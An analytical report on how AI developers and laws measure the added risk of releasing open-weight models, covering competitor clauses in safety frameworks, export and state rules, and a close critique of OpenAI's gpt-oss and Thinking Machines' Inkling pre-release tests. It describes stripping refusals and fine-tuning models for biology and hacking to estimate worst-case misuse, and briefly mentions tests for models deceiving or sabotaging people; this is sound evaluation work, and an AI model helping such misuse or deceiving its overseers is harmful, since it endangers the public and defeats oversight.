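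There is some reason to count closed models in the baseline, because their safeguards are imperfect. The *Second Key Update* (2025) to the *International AI Safety Report* notes that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. But this gives attackers less than having the weights would, and a company can still close an account or fix a weakness. If attackers can use a closed model for half of what they want, an equally capable open model gives them the other half, yet a comparison that treats the closed model as fully available shows no increase. Developers could even add to the risk in turns, with a closed developer relaxing its safeguards because an open model has nearly caught up, and an open developer then publishing its next model because the closed one is already on sale.

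### Better defences

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* qualifies its warning by adding that the risk from new models could stay low, even as they become more capable, if society becomes more resilient and its defences improve. In the earlier example, suppose that defenders cut the harm by 5% after each release. The cut almost cancels the increase, and after fifteen releases the total is 96, slightly below where it began.

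This shows that total harm doesn't have to keep rising, but it doesn't show that the releases were harmless. If defenders would have made the same progress anyway, harm would have fallen to 46 without the fifteen releases. In that case, the releases doubled the harm, even though defenders' progress was reducing it at the same time.

Defenders also use open models and might have made less progress without them. If they had cut harm by only 2.5% each time, the harm without the releases would have been 68. If all of their progress depended on open weights, harm without the releases would have stayed at 100, and publishing the models would have made the world slightly safer. The disagreement is therefore about how much defensive work needs the latest open weights, and how much could be done with older open models or access to closed ones.

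The evidence for relying on better defences is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested, although some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature. Raman and colleagues note that software patches are usually quicker and cheaper than new physical defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They suggest it may make sense to set a firm limit earlier for such weapons and to be more flexible about cyberattacks. The same distinction seems right for the ratchet, because a small increase in hacking ability may last until the next round of patches, while help with a pathogen could remain useful for years.

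### What a fixed baseline can't do

The Frontier Model Forum lists several objections to fixing the baseline at a past date, such as 2023. A developer that holds itself to a 2023 standard may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and probably can't keep this up without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If online fraud rises by 30% because more people bank online, a simple comparison with 2023 would make the increase look like an effect of AI models.

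A fairly good solution to that last problem is to estimate what today's world would be like without modern AI, instead of using an old figure unchanged. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar method. The analyst breaks a threat into steps and uses historical rates, past cases and expert judgement to estimate each step in a world without language models, then repeats the exercise with the models included. This works less well for loss of control, because there is no earlier record of AI systems escaping human direction.

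A fixed pre-AI baseline doesn't show how much harm a developer can still prevent once another company has released a comparable model. Suppose a careless company has published a model that raises the harm from 100 to 150, and a second company is considering releasing an equally dangerous one. Measured against the original 100, the second model appears to add 50. But if every misuser can use the first model instead, withholding the second prevents none of that harm. A developer therefore needs to measure from 150 when deciding whether to release, while a government overseeing the industry also needs to track the total rise from 100.

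### Reporting, cumulative limits and absolute thresholds

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Developers could go further and publish results for both baselines. The fifteenth developer in the sequence would then have to report an increase of 5% over the models already public and 108% over the starting point. This takes little work beyond a second estimate and shows how much risk has accumulated, but it won't stop the accumulation unless a regulator, customer or employee acts on the figures.

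A cumulative limit stops this build-up of risk, but someone has to keep the running total and decide who may use the remaining allowance. If the allowance goes to whoever publishes first, companies have a reason to hurry. Rounding early risk estimates up would unfairly block later models, while rounding them down would let risk keep building. The limit also doesn't bind developers in countries that haven't adopted it.

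An absolute threshold starts from the amount of harm society is willing to accept, whatever the harm was before. Raman and colleagues favour this for the worst risks, with a margin of safety. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest setting the limit well below the level of a human expert, for instance halfway to it, because people can improve the model after release and remove its safeguards. Absolute thresholds are difficult to agree on and to measure against. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* observes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The stable level of tolerable risk that the previous edition called for was therefore still mostly missing a year later.

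These remedies lead to different decisions in the two situations described above. The threshold of 200 in the table is arbitrary.

| Rule | Fifth release in the sequence, bringing harm to 127.6 | New model that adds nothing, with harm already at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% more than the models already public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Report both baselines | Allowed, reported as 5% and 28% | Allowed, reported as 0% and 50% |
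| At most 25% above the starting point | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same cap, with an exception for releases that add nothing | Blocked | Allowed |
| Absolute threshold of 200 | Allowed | Allowed |

The absolute threshold would allow fourteen releases in the original sequence and block the fifteenth. If society could tolerate only 110, the threshold would block the second release. Like the cap, it would also block the harmless newcomer in the last column unless it had the same exception.

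The Frontier Model Forum also mentions that developers could promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry norm, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would help prevent a company from undercutting its rivals by mistake. But the promised standard would fall if the norm fell, so the promise is better suited to slowing a race to the bottom than to preventing risk creep.

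A cap with an exception for releases that add no risk seems the most sensible of these rules, because it limits new increases, and old ones can't be reversed. The rule then depends on how a developer proves that its model qualifies for the exception. Raman and colleagues discuss whether to compare the limit with the average estimate of a model's effect or with the upper end of the uncertainty range. Suppose tests put the added risk at 0%, give or take 6%. The average suggests that the model is harmless, but the increase could be as large as 6%, which is more than any single release in the sequence added. Raman and colleagues say that evaluators should run a larger test when the range overlaps the limit.

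No test will narrow the range of possible added risk to exactly zero, so the exception needs a tolerance of its own. Even with a 1% tolerance, fifteen exempt releases could compound to a 16% increase in risk, and the running total would have to include them.

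## Which baseline companies and lawmakers have chosen

AI companies have so far written most of the rules on baselines for themselves, in documents called safety frameworks. In its framework, a company sets out which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and which safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these documents have served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

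By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon is the weakest case because its framework measures how much a model helps beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other AI models.

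Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral were not among the thirteen, although their open models make up much of the baseline everyone else uses. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities.

The competitor clauses are fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first frameworks, but both added one in early 2025.

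### What the 2025 clauses allowed

| Company and date of text | When the clause applies | What it allows | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lowering its own required safeguards | The overall risk from AI systems, including its own. It must also press the US government to act |
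| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and lacks comparable safeguards | Adjusting its safeguards for that kind of risk, if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and they stay stronger than the other developer's | The change itself, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | Lowering the level of security | Nothing in the clause |
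| Meta, February 2025 | The threat scenario would occur even without its model | Classing the model below "critical" | Nothing in the clause |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Counting this when it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | Nothing in the clause |

Anthropic and OpenAI make the comparison after classifying the model, so it still counts as dangerous and the company has to explain why it is protecting it less. Meta and Microsoft make the comparison during classification. If an equal model is already public, theirs may never count as dangerous, and there is no reduction in safeguards to announce. This design seems more worrying because outsiders would see only a model that had passed its test. Özcan and colleagues add that Meta's framework contained no commitment to disclose anything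 publicly.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes its clause as a response to shifts in the frontier landscape and promises to "rigorously confirm" any shift before acting on it. This is the strictest of the five versions. But Williams and colleagues point out that none of the companies explains how it would make the comparison.

Most of these clauses are about safeguards, such as filters on a closed service, and don't mention publishing weights. The exception is Google DeepMind's, which covers security against theft of the weights and allows a lower level of security if the company decides that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

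Open-weight models still matter a great deal to the other clauses because they easily meet the conditions. An open model that reaches OpenAI's "High" level will almost always lack safeguards comparable to a closed service's, because its developer can't monitor or ban users. A clause that OpenAI wrote with a careless competitor in mind could therefore apply after any sufficiently capable open release, even one by a careful developer.

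### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. On 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This was a limit on absolute risk, and the competitor clause was an exception to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) drops the unilateral limit. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

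Anthropic's reason is a version of the substitution argument applied to development as a whole. The company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The problem with this argument is that every leading company can make it about the others.

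The new policy is still stricter than the old one in some respects. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters, access controls and security for the weights, which are meant to stop its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons. This promise doesn't depend on competitors, and the new policy drops the old clause about lowering required safeguards.

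Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model, but it has to show its reasoning. The requirement applies if the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and its case for proceeding rests partly on what competitors are doing. Its published risk report must then cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
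- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing them
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is small.

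This comes close to reporting against both baselines, with an extra approval step. It doesn't cap the total risk, and someone has to judge what counts as a "major role". The policy also uses something near a pre-AI baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. New open models therefore can't move the threshold, though they can still affect what Anthropic decides to do once a model has crossed it.

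An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a model because of what competitors are doing. Its promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a comparable model elsewhere, open or closed, would release Anthropic from it. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and to delay until it does.

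### The other companies since October 2025

OpenAI's position is less settled. The competitor clause comes from the section on marginal risk in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework v2*. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on compliance with Californian and EU rules that still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), by August the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model was nearing the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

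OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model had met that threshold, the first from OpenAI to do so. The company was still applying the framework then, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for evidence-based safety arguments during training. The 2025 clause is the clearest statement of how OpenAI would respond to a less careful competitor, but it is an unreliable guide to the company's policy in December 2026.

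Meta's "would not occur without this particular model" test may also be out of date, because the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites a newer Meta document, the second version of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google DeepMind's clause dates from September 2025 and Microsoft's from February 2025. Anthropic has revised its policy often, so either of these clauses may have changed since then too.

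Google DeepMind had just changed its position when the GovAI review came out. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that statement in September, but kept the view that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

### Baselines in EU and US law

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues read its Commitment 6, on security, as permitting a comparison with open models. The relief from security requirements appears to cover models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But if the comparison uses general ability, a model that is weaker overall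 but better at biology could lose protection it needs. If someone then stole and published its weights, the effect would be the same as if the company had released them.

Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a developer may use competitors' models as the baseline for its safety measures, such as those against misuse. The Code has no general exemption for open models. Özcan and colleagues explain that it asks their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, because misuse will be hard for them to monitor afterwards.

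A US rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of advanced closed models, but reportedly exempted those weaker than the best open model. The government later rescinded the rule. Under such a rule, each release of a better open model lets companies freely export stronger closed models, and nobody has to estimate how much risk this adds. The exemption probably added little risk where foreign buyers could download the better open model anyway. But that reasoning fails if the closed model is more useful for a particular kind of attack or runs on much cheaper hardware.

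The government took a more direct approach in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. If the weights had been published, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the models.

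California's SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law, appears to use a baseline much closer to the pre-AI one. When deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, a developer may disregard information that people can get in similar form from a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. A company therefore can't argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk just because a competitor has already published an equally dangerous one.

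New textbooks and websites can still change this baseline. If someone gets dangerous instructions from an open model and posts them on a website, the next developer might argue that the information is now available from an ordinary source. Because the exception is about information, it is little help to a developer whose model can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

### A framework written for open weights

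The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were written mostly for closed models. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026 to cover open ones. Z.AI publishes some of the most capable open models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules but also knows what burdens they would impose.

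Concordia AI and Z.AI use comparisons with other models mainly to decide how much testing a release needs. A model well below the best closed models needs only simplified evaluation. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.

The framework has separate rules for publishing the weights, based on three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish them in full. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first. In the red zone, it suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. A model enters the red zone by crossing a "red line" for a specific danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The framework makes no exception for a model that only matches a public one.

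Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened wider access through its service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The developer has to consider four things when setting these limits: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society can cope. To assess what the model makes possible, the framework recommends testing what a well-resourced group could get out of it with further training. It also recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because an open model's developer can't control who uses it or how. An open model can therefore exceed its threshold even if it is no more capable than a closed model that is safe enough with filters.

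An earlier open model might change the threshold only through its effect on society's ability to cope. Defenders who have already adapted to model A may be able to cope with model B, but if A has left them overstretched, B could exceed the threshold even though it is no more capable than A. The framework also recommends periodically reviewing whether the threshold should move as capabilities accumulate, but gives no figure for how much total risk is too much.

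### The same model under different rules

A hypothetical company has trained model B, which gives a person with an undergraduate science degree a lot of help in making a known biological weapon, far more than any model could in 2023. Another developer has already published model A, which gives exactly the same help, and people have removed its refusals. B's developer wants to weaken B's safeguards and perhaps publish its weights.

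| Text | Does A count in B's favour? | Likely result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | The developer may lower its safeguards if it acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not for these protections | It keeps its filters and access controls, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, within limits | It may weaken its safeguards, but must stay more protective than A's developer |
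| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | It may lower its security, or publish if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes | B is below "critical" because the attack could happen without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Yes, as one factor | It may give B a lower danger rating, or none |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly for security; unclear for safety | No security relief if the exemption covers only weaker models |
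| US export rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Only if B is weaker than A | No exemption, because B is equal |
| California's SB 53 | No | The risk counts, and the developer has to deal with it in its public documents |
| Open-weight framework, November 2026 | For the amount of testing, but not for the red lines | The developer suspends the release if B crosses a red line |

Some of these results differ because the texts govern different decisions. SB 53 doesn't forbid the developer from publishing B, and the export rule didn't cover filters. But Meta's 2025 test and the red lines in the November 2026 framework apply to much the same question and could still lead to opposite answers. Meta's test wouldn't class B as critical, because A exists, while the framework would require the developer to delay B if it crossed a red line, whatever A could do.

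Read strictly, OpenAI's condition gives a company some room to relax the safeguards on a closed service, but almost no support for publishing an open model as dangerous as A. A closed version of B could easily have better safeguards than A, even after OpenAI weakened them. An open version would be hard to release under this condition because anyone could remove its refusals, as people did with A's. It might qualify if its developer had kept the dangerous material out of the training data, but then it wouldn't be as dangerous as A.

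If B is even slightly better than A, the EU and US exemptions don't apply. The company clauses are more flexible. Google DeepMind can consider whether the difference is "meaningful", and OpenAI can consider whether the overall risk rises "meaningfully". Meta's test is the most permissive because A is still enough for the attack, so B remains below "critical" even if it makes the attack more likely to succeed. A moving baseline can raise the total risk through small steps like this one.

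The legal exemptions have the opposite weakness. They set a precise limit on a quantity that nobody can measure precisely, so a developer could claim an exemption by switching to a test on which B scores slightly below A.

### What companies do in practice

A company may act more or less cautiously than its policy requires. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. Meta may have done one privately, but outsiders couldn't check. Özcan and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify whether companies implement their frameworks or whether the frameworks work.

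Anthropic has acted more cautiously than its written policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. In the policy's appendix, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases not listed there, but it promises a delay only in situations that depend on competitors. Two days after the pause, version 3.4 was still the current policy, so the company had changed its practice without changing the document.

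Counting competitor clauses doesn't show how often companies use them. A company may have a clause for years without invoking it. A company without one can still look at what its rivals have released and decide that its own safeguards are excessive. It may even do so more freely, because it has never promised to announce the change.

Some of the new requirements would make it easier to check what companies do. Anthropic has promised to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, and to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. The review does not cover whether the decisions were right, so a reviewer could confirm that the board approved a comparison with a competitor's model even if the comparison was wrong.

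## Developers' tests before releasing gpt-oss and Inkling

A company that publishes a model because similar ones are already public has to compare its model with those. In August 2025, OpenAI explained how it did this for gpt-oss, and in July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by Mira Murati, did the same for its model Inkling. The gpt-oss study is outdated, since today's open models are far stronger than any it covered. But it is detailed enough to show which errors such a comparison can contain, and whether they make a release look safer or more dangerous than it is.

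### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Developers had often tested open models by measuring how reliably they refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can alter. Working at OpenAI, they tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it to do harm. They tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models on biology and cyberattacks. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the threshold for it.

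Their imagined attacker has technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The richest attackers of this kind may therefore have enough money to train such a model and mainly lack the expertise.

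A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Novices have far fewer resources than the attacker in the study, but testing with a stronger attacker is still sensible because a novice can download a version that someone more capable has trained. The study didn't cover every way this could happen. METR (2025), an evaluation nonprofit that reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI had told METR to treat such cases as out of scope.

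Wallace and colleagues made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and found that its general abilities were intact. They then made versions with extra training in biology or hacking, using the in-house system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. OpenAI didn't release any of these versions.

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was OpenAI's o3. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what a determined person could get from a closed service by evading its safeguards. o3 was also a useful reference point because OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High" in both fields.

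### What the biology tests found

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own and worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on four more. The table gives the results for the version of gpt-oss with extra biology training.

| Test | Task | Expert level | Compared with open rivals | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
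| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published lab procedure | 54% | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished lab procedure | 36.4% | Significantly above all three | Lower |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expertise | – | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing; the other two not tested | Similar |

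The expert level shown for the two tests of lab procedures is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. For Tacit Knowledge, it is how often the experts' most common answer was correct. Gpt-oss beat the experts only on the long written answers. It was good at questions answerable from the literature, and much weaker at working out why an experiment had gone wrong.

gpt-oss's one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to rely on. o3 ranks first on the same test in OpenAI's model card, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss is 1.2 points behind. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a version from shortly before the release, while the card covers the final one. They also warn that some of their results are uncertain by several points.

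Gpt-oss beat the open rivals on TroubleshootingBench even without the extra biology training. This result is harder to dismiss because the models can't simply have memorised the answers. OpenAI built the test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own labs and that nobody could find online.

### What the cyber tests found

OpenAI tested cyberattack skills with puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated computer networks. Extra training made little difference. The specially trained version came within three percentage points of o3 on the professional-level puzzles, and no model broke into any of the networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably be detected doing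 so on a live system.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. This was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it was a weak basis for predicting how the next model would perform, because developers were working hard to improve these skills for commercial reasons.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on these tests, not with the three open rivals, so the results can't show whether gpt-oss was the best open model for hacking at the time. On cyberattacks, OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was well below the danger threshold, which would have been a good reason to release it even if no other open model had existed.

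### How OpenAI reached its conclusion

OpenAI concluded that a skilled attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to "High", and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss was below the "High" threshold because it generally scored below o3, which was itself below the threshold. This argument depends heavily on how OpenAI had classified o3. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert level on every biology test but one, ProtocolQA, out of four, so its ProtocolQA result seemed especially important to the classification. OpenAI told METR that it had set numerical thresholds in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but can't check how close either model was to "High".

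All the models were compared with browsing turned off. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. The specially trained version generally scored higher than any other open model, but usually not by much. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

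This is the more modest form of the substitution argument, because OpenAI accepted that the release might add some risk and judged that risk small enough. Wallace and colleagues cite the model's absolute capability as well as the comparison, and they warn that risk could ratchet up across successive open releases.

### Why the comparison probably overstates the added risk in biology

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra biology training and a web browser. It tested rival open models without that training and, on its own biology tests, without browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from the rival models.

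In a hypothetical example, extra training raises gpt-oss's score on a test from 40% to 46%, and a rival without that training scores 43%. Gpt-oss appears to add three points. But if the same training would raise the rival's score to 47%, an attacker would do better with the rival, and gpt-oss adds nothing on that test. A baseline that is too low makes the release look more dangerous than it is, so correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion.

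SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were released too late to be included, so DeepSeek R1-0528 was the only open model in the comparison. Including the other two could not have increased the lead of OpenAI's model over its best open rival, and could easily have shrunk it. OpenAI also says that the browsing set-up for DeepSeek R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty, so the gap of 3–5 points may be slightly off.

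OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and further general training might have improved the model more than their method did. But they tried much harder to improve gpt-oss than its rivals, so the gap in scores is more likely to be too large than too small.

### What the test scores leave out

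An attacker's choice of model depends on more than test scores. Wallace and colleagues say they treated scores as the only factor, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and how often they make things up. The smaller gpt-oss model, for instance, runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. If that gave access to people who couldn't run rival models, like the 20 newcomers in the earlier worked example, biology tests would not detect the added risk.

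The comparison also used different open models for different tests, and OpenAI found that none was consistently the best. A good all-round model could therefore still help attackers who use only one model, as in the earlier example of the malware and the email.

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for steps in creating a threat. The study had no human participants attempt those steps, so nobody can convert a five-point lead into a number of extra attacks. A later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the ICLR 2026 conference, concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". The original abstract referred to capabilities instead, which was more careful. The newer claim may well be true, but supporting it takes a further argument about who would use the model and what would otherwise have stopped them.

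### "Substantially" without a number

OpenAI never said how large a lead would have counted as substantial. Its model's lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a significant lead can still be too small to help anyone build a weapon. A lead within the margin of error can also be real. The 3–5 point gap on SecureBio's tests is equally hard to interpret. On the 101-question virology test, a gap of that size would be three to five questions.

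OpenAI could have set a limit before seeing the results. For example, it could have said it would hold the release and investigate further if its model led the best open model by more than five points on any two tests. Five would have been arbitrary, but outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI kept to it. METR similarly suggests that a company could share the "High" thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before it starts testing.

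A limit would also have needed a date for the baseline, because the list of rivals changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and added the other two when they came out partway through. It says these newer models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing. A delay like this can make a model look safer even if the testing leads to no changes, because competitors release their own models in the meantime.

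Updating the list is reasonable because, if Kimi K2 is already public, leaving it out would overstate what withholding gpt-oss could achieve. But the release decision then depends partly on timing, and a company that expects to fail its own test has a reason to wait for another developer to release a comparable model first.

### How independent was the review?

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty lab procedures and created a new test whose questions weren't online.

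The reviewers could improve the study but had little influence over the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out long experiments. METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. An internal group at OpenAI reviewed the results and decided gpt-oss was below "High".

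Independent evidence is scarcest on the question that matters most for substitution, which is whether other open models had caught up with gpt-oss. SecureBio's tests showed gpt-oss ahead of the one competing open model they included. The evidence that others had caught up came from OpenAI's own follow-up tests. Those results may well be accurate, but OpenAI ran the tests while it was planning to publish the model.

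Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's approach a "moving target" that depends on internal frameworks and lacks external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Those releases support OpenAI's view that withholding gpt-oss would have had little lasting effect. They also mean OpenAI's careful tests did nothing to stop the capabilities of open models from rising.

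### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic in benchmarks. The company also didn't claim to have the best open model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a score of 63.8% for Inkling on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 82.7% for GLM-5.2, which was already public. On SWEBench Pro, a software-engineering test, Inkling scored 54.3% and GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%.

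Substitution was easier to argue for Inkling than for gpt-oss because the public already had models with higher general scores. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the company mainly asked whether publishing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company used three kinds of test.

Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, and many other kinds of misuse. They also paired harmful requests with similar-looking innocent ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The results were in line with those of other open models.

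Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- FAR.AI tested dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work.

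Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling that no longer refused requests, to estimate what an attacker could get from the model. It doesn't report giving these versions extra training in biology or hacking, as OpenAI did, so it appears to have assumed a weaker attacker. Such training may add only modestly to a model's abilities in biology, because most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version came from ending refusals and from web browsing. But Thinking Machines' tests can't show how much it would have added to Inkling.

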